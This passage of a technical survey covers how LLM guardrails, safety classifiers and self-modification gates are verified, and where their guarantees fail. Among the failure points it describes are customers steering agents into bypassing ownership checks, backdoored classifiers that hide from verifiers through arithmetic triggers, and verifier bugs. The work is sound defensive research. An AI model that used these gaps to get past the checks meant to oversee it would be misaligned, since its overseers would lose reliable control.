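| Safety policy added to the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% | 14.8 |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% | 33.4 |
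| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% | 30.4 |

PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful answers and refused 23 more safe prompts than the judge. Each method is reported at only one setting, so it is unclear whether a different threshold would reduce PL-Guard's refusals without allowing more harmful answers. The rules may also suit XSTest better than ordinary traffic, because Chatterji and colleagues wrote them for this benchmark, with help from GPT-5.5. Increasing the number of facts from four to 16 cut harmful answers from four to one, and a version with 24 facts did no better.

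In one failure, a user asked how to obtain another person's official record. Phi-3 estimated a probability of 0.060 that the request was harmful and 0.107 that the draft answer gave harmful instructions. ProbLog correctly multiplied these to get 0.006, and the system kept the answer. If both scores had been 0.9, the product would have been 0.81 and the system would have refused. Chatterji and colleagues note that the benchmark's "unsafe" label is debatable because the answer directed the user to the proper government office.

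As with an exact solver, the guarantee covers only the step from the scores to the verdict. It does not cover PL-Guard's final answer, because the original language model writes that answer after receiving the recommendation and may not follow it.

### Rules on internal features

In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) describe a guardrail, also called ConceptGuard, that applies rules to features extracted from the protected model's activations. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which represents each activation vector as a combination of many features with only a few active at a time, on first-layer activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as it read 1,500 harmful prompts. From the 8,192 features, they kept 134 that responded to meaningful words. Their best rule blocks a prompt if at least eight features have activations above a threshold at the same token.

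This rule blocked 78.8% of 250 harmful prompts and 21.6% of 250 harmless ones. The small safety classifier Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked 39.2% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. Aswal and Hudelot chose the thresholds and the number eight by trying many settings, apparently on these same prompts, so the rule's figures are probably too favourable. The thresholds have zero slope almost everywhere, and no gradient from the rules reaches the features.

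The features are also less specific than the design suggests. Of the 134, 131 responded strongly to the same broad category, "illegal and dangerous activities". Aswal and Hudelot looked for features only in harmful prompts, so their selection did not favour features that stay inactive on harmless text. A rule that blocked a prompt whenever any one of the features was active blocked 91.2% of harmless prompts.

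This kind of rule would be easy to verify over a box of first-layer activations. Each feature is a weighted sum followed by a function that never decreases, so its lowest value in the box has the same closed form as the lowest score of a linear head. If the lowest values of at least eight features exceed their thresholds, the guardrail blocks every point in the box.

### Correct verdicts from wrong scores

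The formulas in R²-Guard and ProbLog are differentiable, so a developer could train the scorers on final verdicts alone, without labelling each fact. Layers built on SMT solvers also allow this. But SATNet's failure on images of Sudoku puzzles showed that such training may not teach the scorers the intended facts, and they can get facts wrong even when every verdict is right.

A wrong verdict, like a conflict core, does not show which score caused it. Suppose a guardrail reports a violation when a request is harmful and the answer gives instructions, and it multiplies the scores for these two conditions. The assistant refuses a harmful request, and the scorer correctly gives 0.9 for harmfulness but wrongly gives 0.8 for instructions. The loss −log(1 − 0.72) has a slope of 2.9 in the harmfulness score and 3.2 in the instructions score, so gradient descent lowers the correct score almost as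 fast as the wrong one.

More data of the same kind may not fix this. Each pair in the table lists the score for a harmful request and then the score for instructions.

| Exchange | Correct scores | Swapped scores | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks how to break into an account and gets instructions | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | Yes |
| A user asks the same question and gets a refusal | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | No |
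| A user asks for a bread recipe and gets one | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | No |
| A user asks for the capital of France and gets it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |

The swapped scores always give the correct verdict, so their loss is zero and training doesn't change them. The error appears when the developer adds a rule that warns anyone who makes a harmful request. The guardrail then warns the user who asked for a bread recipe, but not the one who was refused help breaking into an account. The scorer could also set the instructions score to 1 everywhere and let the other score alone determine the verdict.

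Labelling some examples for each fact rules out these solutions. R²-Guard and PL-Guard avoid the problem by leaving the scorers unchanged, so they cannot use errors in the verdict to improve the scorers.

### Running a checker instead of imitating it

If a program can already decide whether an action is allowed, there seems to be little reason to train a classifier to do the same. This is clearest for agents, language models that call tools, for example to cancel an airline ticket. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) studied "symbolic guardrails", ordinary code that checks such calls before they run. One check rejects a cancellation unless the ticket belongs to the user. A classifier that agreed with this check 99.9% of the time would make 1,000 mistakes per million calls and have no advantage over the check.

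Hong and colleagues examined the policies for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks. The share was lowest for the medical policy, which language models had generated, at 34 of 57. Without that policy, the overall share would be 59 of 69 (86%). However, only seven of the 80 agent safety benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed stated requirements precisely enough for anyone to verify.

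When the policy was only in the prompt, the airline agent broke an enforceable requirement in 52% of tasks with GPT-4o and 20% with GPT-5. The guardrails guarantee a rate of zero because the code rejects every call that fails a check. The agents completed at least as many tasks with the guardrails as without them. With GPT-5, the success rate rose from 0.68 to 0.70 for the airline agent and from 0.59 to 0.72 for the in-car assistant, but only the second increase was statistically significant. One explanation is that a rejected call returns an error message, which lets the agent try something else.

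Some checks still depend on a learned model for their facts. In six of the 16 airline tools, the agent must supply extra information, such as the user's ID. If a customer persuades the agent to enter the ticket holder's ID instead of their own, the ownership check on its own will not catch it. Taking the ID from the login session would prevent this.

Code could not enforce requirements about tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or matters of interpretation. For example, the airline agent may offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks for it. A developer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but that rule is different and much cruder. A learned model can judge what counts as asking, but it would need human labels because there is no checker to imitate.

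Training a classifier to imitate a checker makes more sense when the checker can run during training but not in deployment. A bank has to decide on each transfer within seconds, but it may not know which transfers were fraudulent until a month later, when a program can label them exactly. A classifier can learn to predict those labels from the facts available when the transfer is made. The checker may also be too slow to run on every action, for example if it has to execute code in an isolated environment. A classifier can then choose which actions to check, but the checker's guarantee does not cover the rest.

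### The case against classifiers as gates

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, argues that classifiers cannot safely control a system that keeps modifying itself, but that verifiers can. The system proposes changes to its own weights, and a gate accepts or rejects each one. At step *n*, the gate accepts a share δₙ of unsafe changes and a share *T*ₙ of safe ones. Scrivens requires the sum of all δₙ to be finite, which limits the total risk, and the sum of all *T*ₙ to be infinite, so that the system can keep improving.

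These conditions address a real problem, because small error rates accumulate over many proposals. In one of Scrivens's experiments, about 81% of random changes were unsafe. If a gate wrongly accepted 0.1% of those unsafe changes, it would have about a 56% chance of accepting at least one in 1,000 random proposals.

The proof uses Hölder's inequality to show that

*T*ₙ ≤ *C*δₙ^β,

where β is below 1 and *C* depends on how the distributions of safe and unsafe changes overlap. Suppose *C* = 2, β = 0.75 and the gate becomes stricter over time, so that δₙ = 1/*n*². Then *T*ₙ is at most 2/*n*^1.5, and these limits add up to less than 5.3 however long the process runs. The gate keeps the total risk finite only by almost ceasing to accept improvements. Scrivens proves this for any δₙ that falls at least as fast as a constant times 1/*n^p*, with *p* above 1.

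The proposed verifier starts from weights that are safe by a margin *m*. If a change of size *s* in the weights can alter the system's behaviour by at most *Ls*, where *L* is a Lipschitz constant, then every change smaller than *m*/*L* is safe. The verifier accepts these changes and rejects all others, so δₙ is zero.

The proof applies to any method of accepting changes, learned or not, so it does not establish a contrast between classifiers and verifiers. It assumes that if a set of changes has a positive probability of containing a safe one, it also has a positive probability of containing an unsafe one. A ball that contains only safe changes violates this assumption. The ball test is also a binary classifier, since it compares one number with a threshold. A learned classifier that accepted only changes inside the ball would have the same error rates.

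Scrivens's own setup also conflicts with the assumption. It defines safety as a fixed function of the weights, so each setting of the weights is either safe or unsafe, and the two distributions cannot overlap for a gate that reads all the weights. They can overlap if the gate reads only a summary, such as the 13 statistics used in some of the experiments. Scrivens lists perfectly separable distributions as an exception to the theorem but does not apply the exception to classifiers that read every weight. Those classifiers may have failed because they had only 300 or 1,000 examples for learning a complicated boundary in 240 dimensions.

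### Testing the ball verifier

In the experiments, all 18 classifiers accepted some unsafe changes, while the ball verifier accepted 500 out of 500 changes without an error, but it was tested on changes about 30 times smaller. The random change to each weight had a standard deviation of 0.01 in the main classifier tests and 0.00033 in the ball verifier test. With changes of 0.01, the ball verifier accepted nothing. With the smaller changes, practically every proposal fell inside the ball, so a gate that accepted everything would have scored just as well.

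Another experiment drew safe and unsafe changes from two overlapping Gaussian distributions. Scrivens reports that when the distributions were furthest apart, no classifier could accept more than 95 safe changes out of 500 within a fixed risk budget, and compares this with 500 for the ball verifier. The figure of 500 cannot apply here, because under these distributions every ball has some probability of containing unsafe changes.

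The guarantee also requires a valid *L*. Scrivens calculates analytical bounds for networks with up to 17,408 weights, but these bounds allow only tiny changes, with a radius of 0.00003 for the largest network. Other experiments estimated *L* by sampling and multiplied the result by 2.5. In one of five runs with a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles, the verifier accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. A sound verifier never accepts an unsafe change, so the estimate of *L* or some other assumption must have been wrong.

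In the largest experiment, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 200 steps. The ball verifier accepted 158 steps, and a safety test of ten adversarial prompts approved the other 42. When Scrivens repeated the run with 50 prompts, the safety test rejected 20 of the 49 models it checked, and the final model did not pass. Scrivens acknowledges that the guarantee at this scale depends on the estimated *L*. A valid *L* may not exist, because the margin appears to be the share of prompts the model passes. That share changes in jumps, so an arbitrarily small change in the weights could lower it from 1 to 0.98.

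The ball idea is more reliable for a linear safety head, where the effect of a weight change is easy to bound. After its training step, the earlier two-weight head had a lowest raw score of 0.489 over its box, and a threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a raw score of 0.405. The coordinates in the box are at most 1 and 0.8, so if a later update changes each weight and the bias by at most 0.029, no score in the box can fall by more than 0.029 × (1 + 0.8 + 1), or about 0.081. The whole box still passes, and the developer can accept the update without rerunning the verifier, provided the transformer beneath the head has not changed.

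## Where the guarantee is lost

A verified linear head still meets its specification after a small update if its lowest score has enough margin. That margin must also cover every other approximation between the training loss and the classifier that screens real prompts. Conservative approximations only reduce accuracy or add computing time, but optimistic ones can make a false specification look proved.

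### Smoothed minima

A rule with several parts holds only if its lowest margin is positive. The exact minimum sends a gradient only to the lowest part, so developers often train on a smoothed version. *STLCG++* (2025), which describes software for training with Signal Temporal Logic, lists two typical choices. For margins *a*₁ to *a*ₙ and a sharpness *k*, they are

weighted average = Σ *a*ᵢ exp(−*ka*ᵢ) / Σ exp(−*ka*ᵢ)

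log-sum-exp = −(1/*k*) log Σ exp(−*ka*ᵢ).

Suppose a rule has two parts with margins of −0.1 and 0.9, and *k* is 2. The rule fails because its lowest margin is negative. The weighted average gives the two parts weights of 0.88 and 0.12 and comes to +0.02, so the rule is wrongly counted as satisfied. The log-sum-exp minimum is −0.16, so the rule is correctly counted as failed.

The two formulas always err in these directions. A weighted average can't be lower than the smallest number in it, so it never understates the minimum. In the log-sum-exp formula, the sum contains the term for the lowest margin plus other positive terms, and these can only push the result further down. Each of the *n* terms is at most as large as the one for the lowest margin, so the error is at most

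log *n* / *k*,

as Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020) prove in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*. In the example this limit is 0.35, but the actual error is only 0.06. *Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) gives a tighter limit that uses the gap between the two lowest margins, and here it comes to 0.063.

The log-sum-exp minimum can still be too cautious to be useful. Over 10,000 prompts with *k* = 2, it could be 4.6 below the true minimum. With *k* = 100, the largest possible error is 0.09, but nearly all the gradient goes to the few prompts with the lowest values. *STLCG++* describes raising the sharpness during training as common practice. This shrinks the weighted average's error, but the average can still be above the true minimum, and *Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable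 Classification* (2022) warns that such an average can be positive when the true value is negative.

For "or", which takes a maximum, the errors reverse direction, and log-sum-exp overestimates the margin. If two alternatives have margins of −0.1 and −0.3, both fail, but the log-sum-exp maximum is +0.16. Gilpin and colleagues therefore use log-sum-exp for minima and the weighted average for maxima. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) uses log-sum-exp for both and subtracts log 2 / *k* from the maximum of two values, which gives −0.19 here. The same correction would fix the "or" in Quantitative Linear Logic, where two statements that are each violated by 0.5 had a combined loss of −0.19. Adding log 2 raises that loss to the correct value of 0.5.

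"Not" swaps the directions again, since flipping the sign of a lower bound produces an upper bound. Gilpin and colleagues avoid this by rewriting each rule so that "not" applies only to single comparisons. Soundness also depends on the sign convention. *STLCCP* (2023) uses a log-average-exp minimum, which is never below the true minimum and would give +0.18 in the first example. This is sound in that paper because values at or below zero mean success there, but the same formula would give an unsound check under the usual convention.

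The simplest fix is to use a smoothed minimum only for training and the exact minimum for the final check, which needs no gradient. The margins must also be sound lower bounds rather than values at sampled points.

### How training exploits optimistic errors

Training adjusts the weights to improve the approximation, whether or not the true margin improves. In the first example, if the first margin stays at −0.1 and the second falls from 0.9 to 0.54, the weighted average rises from 0.02 to 0.04. The training objective has improved, although the rule is still false and one of its parts has become weaker. With log-sum-exp, no change to the second margin can raise the result above −0.1.

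Errors that are small on average can cause the same problem. Suppose 1,000 candidate networks all have a true margin of −0.1, and an approximation adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical network would still appear to fail, but the one with the largest upward error would probably score about +0.06, and choosing the highest score selects that network. If the approximation can only err downwards, no network can score above −0.1.

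Training on a sound bound can make the network easier to analyse instead of safer, as with IBP and the two-unit classifier, but a verifier can still prove more about the network as a result.

An attack guided by an optimistic training loss can miss nearly every violation, as the network trained with Gödel logic showed. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) deliberately created a similar mismatch by training 26 small networks to resist an attack everywhere except at 260 planted points, which the networks had to misclassify. Much stronger attacks, with up to 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, failed to find a counterexample in the regions around 206 of these points. A network can therefore pass very thorough attacks and still violate its specification. The result doesn't measure how often such failures occur in ordinary training, which has no term that plants them.

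### Early stopping, rounding and tolerances

A direct search for the lowest score gives an overly optimistic result if it stops early. As with the earlier dual certificates, the fix is to take the bound from a dual solution and check that solution's conditions separately.

Relaxing yes-or-no variables can lead to a different error. An exact verifier may use a variable that is 1 when a ReLU is on and 0 when it is off. Allowing values in between makes the search easier but adds combinations that the network cannot produce. If even this larger set contains no counterexample, the specification holds, so the relaxation itself is cautious. The guarantee is lost when someone rounds a fractional answer and trusts the result.

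The four contradictory clauses used earlier, from "*a* or *b*" to "not *a* or not *b*", can be written as the inequalities *a* + *b* ≥ 1, *a* + (1 − *b*) ≥ 1, and so on. Setting *a* = *b* = 0.5 satisfies all four inequalities, but rounding both values up to 1 breaks the last clause. If the clauses describe a counterexample, the relaxed answer is a false alarm. If they are rules that a guardrail's decision must satisfy, the rounded decision breaks one of them even though the relaxed solution satisfied them all. Checking the rounded answer against the original clauses catches both errors.

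*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that builds this check into the network. It turns 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into small ReLU networks whose inputs range from 0 to 1. One output shows whether the formula is true. The other becomes positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1, and the query rejects such inputs. Since the correct answers are known in advance, the benchmark can also expose faulty verifiers.

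Solvers commonly treat a value such as 0.000001 as 0. If a constraint limits a unit's output to 1,000,000 times its on-off variable, a unit that the solver treats as off can then output 1. This produces false counterexamples, which a developer can detect by running the network on them. A tolerance at the threshold is more dangerous, because a solver may report a lower bound slightly above the true minimum and so "prove" a specification that the network violates. The developer should require the bound to exceed the threshold by more than the accumulated tolerance, or recompute it from the dual solution, rounding each step so that the bound can only decrease.

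The competition's organisers found that a network could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so a counterexample on one machine might not be one on another. They scored the tools once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, which accepts more counterexamples. With the tolerance, the number of proofs credited to SobolBox fell from 1,122 to 740 and the number credited to NeuralSAT fell from 1,382 to 1,370, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, kept all 1,493. The lost proofs presumably concerned specifications for which another tool had found a point almost exactly on the threshold.

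### Bugs in verifiers

A verifier based on a sound method can still give false proofs if its code has a bug. Under the strict scoring, the competition recorded 55 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for SobolBox, five for NeuralSAT and two for CORA. But the competition can expose a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, which is least likely for the hardest specifications.

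Zhou and colleagues designed their planted counterexamples to fill this gap. Any verifier that "proves" one of those 206 cases must be wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both gave false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. In one setting, each tool "proved" all nine false specifications when it split cases by ReLU. Both tools computed bounds with the same library, which treated all pooling windows as if they did not overlap and gave wrong bounds without a warning when they did. Its developers corrected the error after receiving the test cases.

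The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs in 19 of 20 cases on small transformers and in all ten cases on one network with a curved activation function. Marabou's developers suspected the tool's connection to an outside solver, but the cause remains unknown. The 2024 version gave no false proofs on the networks it supported, which did not include the transformers.

A second verifier is a weak check if it shares code with the first. For example, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT would have confirmed each other's mistake. A certificate that a small, separate program can check offers better protection. Developers can also plant known failures in a classifier with the same design as their own and test whether the verifier misses them.

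### Proofs in exact arithmetic

Even a correct verifier may prove a property of a different function from the one that runs. Computers round after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100 from left to right, because rounding removes each 0.4. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors may add the terms of a sum in different orders depending on the software, the hardware and the number of inputs they process together.

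In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish soundness for a network evaluated in exact arithmetic from soundness for the deployed network. Several verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but the bounds they compute are for the network's output in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that such a bound can exclude values the deployed network produces.

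They tested this on altered versions of an MNIST classifier, each with a hidden component that reacted to the computer's arithmetic rather than to the image. The classifiers were normally 98.11% accurate, but under the triggering arithmetic their accuracy fell to 0.11%. One version reacted to numerical precision and three to the order of addition. Of these three, the one that was easiest for a verifier to catch misbehaved in five of eight ordinary combinations of software, processor and batch size. The second easiest misbehaved in one, and the hardest in none. In one setup, the version that was easiest to catch failed on single images but worked normally on batches of ten.

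In the table, "caught" means the verifier certified none of the first 100 test images, and "missed" means it certified at least one despite the hidden behaviour.

| Verifiers | Precision | Order: easy | Order: medium | Order: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN | Missed | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ, RefineZono | Missed | Caught | Caught | Missed |

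β-CROWN gave the same results on a processor with 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic and on a graphics card. Szász and colleagues attribute the second group's success on the medium version to luck, since wider intervals or a different order of addition happened to cover the hidden behaviour.

These failures required someone to tamper with the weights, so they matter most to a developer who downloads a classifier from elsewhere. Interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if the hardware always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the hardware. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors are easier to bound, but they do not offer a verifier that solves the problem.

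### A certificate that allows for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, repairs one kind of certificate, which uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, here for changes in the input instead of the weights. If the margin at *x* exceeds *L*ε, the answer at *x* holds everywhere within distance ε. *L* is usually an overestimate, so one might hope that the spare margin absorbs any rounding errors.

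The guarantee nearly holds for ordinary networks. Murray found false certificates on three image classifiers, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found none. But someone who controls the weights can enlarge the rounding errors without changing *L*. In tampered versions of the three classifiers, the search disproved 24, 204 and 370 certificates, or between 0.25% and 7.9% of those issued.

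The repaired check requires

measured margin − *L*ε − *E*_centre − *E*_ball > 0.

*E*_centre bounds the difference between the measured and exact margins at *x*. *L*ε bounds how much the exact margin can change between *x* and another input within ε, and *E*_ball bounds the rounding error at that other input. Both error bounds hold for any order of addition, provided the hardware follows the standard rounding rules. On the tampered networks, the new check certified nothing at the standard radii.

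The table shows the share of test inputs that each network classified correctly and the check certified. All the networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column uses an additional 64-bit run to measure some of the errors instead of assuming their worst-case values.

| Data | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
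| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS particle physics | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST characters, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST characters, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

CIFAR-10 is the outlier because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, while *L*ε depends on the radius. CIFAR-10 input vectors are about 207 times as long as the certified radius, compared with 35 times for the 62-class character task, which used the same architecture. Wider networks also lost more certificates. On HIGGS, the share of inputs certified fell by 0.42 percentage points with 128-neuron layers and by 5.93 points with 1,024-neuron layers. Each certificate took 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of at most about three minutes per network.

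The check certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, which is a serious limit for safety classifiers because developers often run language models in 16 bits or fewer. Murray's program rejects any layer in which the number of inputs times the relative rounding error is 1 or more. For a head that reads 4,096 activations, this product is 2 in the 16-bit format Murray studied and 0.00024 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the products of weights and activations had an average size of 0.05, rounding could change the raw score by up to about 0.05 in 32-bit arithmetic, but only by up to about 10⁻¹⁰ in 64-bit arithmetic. A developer could therefore run the small head in 64 bits with almost no extra computation and subtract the remaining error from the head's margin.

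This would not cover the transformer underneath. Murray's theory applies to networks of ordinary layers with activation functions that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU, but transformers use softmax, which does introduce rounding. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theorems, but the program that issues the certificates is separate, unverified Python code.

### Changes after verification

Several changes besides fine-tuning invalidate a certificate. Developers often compress a classifier before deployment by storing its weights with fewer digits or removing some of them. They may also change its threshold or the text template around each prompt. Any of these changes can raise or lower the score, so the old certificate could be wrong in either direction.

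After its training step, the earlier two-weight head had weights (2.05, −0.92), a bias of 0.2 and a lowest raw score of 0.489, above its threshold of 0.405. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.25 gives weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0.25, which lowers the minimum score to 0.45, and the box still passes. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 0.5 gives the same weights but a bias of 0, which lowers the minimum to 0.2, so the specification fails.

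The safest repair is to verify the final file after compression and record its fingerprint, so that the guardrail can reject any other version. The alternative, as with small updates to the linear head, is to bound the effect of the change and subtract that bound from the old margin. Murray notes that, for compressed networks, differential verification bounds the difference between the original and new outputs over a region. Most existing methods of this kind assume exact arithmetic, so they still need an allowance for rounding.

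### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

A proof can hold for the deployed classifier and still offer little protection. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A standard certificate gives a distance within which the classifier's answer stays the same, but doesn't show that the answer is right. A classifier that gives the same answer to everything can therefore be certified on every input. An input that an attacker has already changed to make the classifier get it wrong can also receive a certificate.

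Cullen and colleagues also point out that an attacker who can see certificates learns where not to search. What a certificate covers depends on how distance is measured. In 4,096 dimensions, a certificate for a Euclidean ball of radius 0.64 guarantees nothing once every coordinate has moved by more than 0.01. Cullen and colleagues worry most that the word "guarantee" could lead users to expect protection against all attacks and neglect other safeguards.

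The best reply, which Cullen and colleagues discuss, is that partial protection still improves security, because a guardrail that provably blocks some attacks forces the attacker to look for others. They accept this but expect the false confidence to outweigh the benefit. They present no case in which a certificate led a developer to drop another defence, so the size of that risk is unknown. The risk also depends on how developers report their results, since "proved for every prompt with up to two replaced tokens" is much harder to misread than "certified robust".

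Their first objection applies less to the specifications used for safety classifiers. A standard certificate takes the classifier's prediction for an input as its starting point, whether that prediction is right or wrong. A developer who specifies that every point in a harmful region must score above the threshold sets the correct answer in advance, so a successful proof rules out wrong answers in that region. The developer still needs to report a measured false-alarm rate alongside the proof, and the objection about coverage still applies.

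### What each training method leaves to prove

The second column of the table describes the training signal, assuming exact arithmetic. Every check in the third column must use the final weights and account for rounding in the deployed system.

| Training method | Sound during training? | Check needed afterwards | What is then proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or adversarial training | No | Sound verifier | The score stays above the threshold throughout each verified region |
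| Linear head trained on its worst corner | Yes, and exact | Recalculate the worst corner | Every activation vector in the box scores as harmful, but not every harmful prompt |
| IBP, CROWN-IBP or a dual bound | Yes, for the current weights | Recalculate the bound or use a tighter verifier | The score stays above the threshold throughout each region whose bound passes |
| SABR or MTL-IBP | No | Sound verifier, preferably complete | The same, for each region the verifier can prove |
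| Differentiable logic | No, because it searches only some points | Verifier for a true-or-false version of the rule | The rule holds throughout each verified region |
| Training through SATNet or a rounded solver | No | Exact check of each answer against the rules | That answer obeys the rules, if the estimates behind it are right |
| Counterexample-guided training | Not until the loop ends | Sound verifier that finds no counterexample | The specification holds throughout the region |
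| Sampled program paths | No | Sound analysis of all paths | The program is safe for the inputs analysed |
| Contraction penalty | No | Interval bounds or an exact formula | Each certified decision survives small shifts in the word embeddings |
| Training on masked text | No bound involved | Statistical test on many masked copies | With a stated confidence, the guardrail still blocks the prompt after a limited number of token replacements |
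| Projected last layer with clipped inputs | Only once the projections converge | Check of the last layer over the whole box | The output rule holds for every input, if the clipping stays in place |
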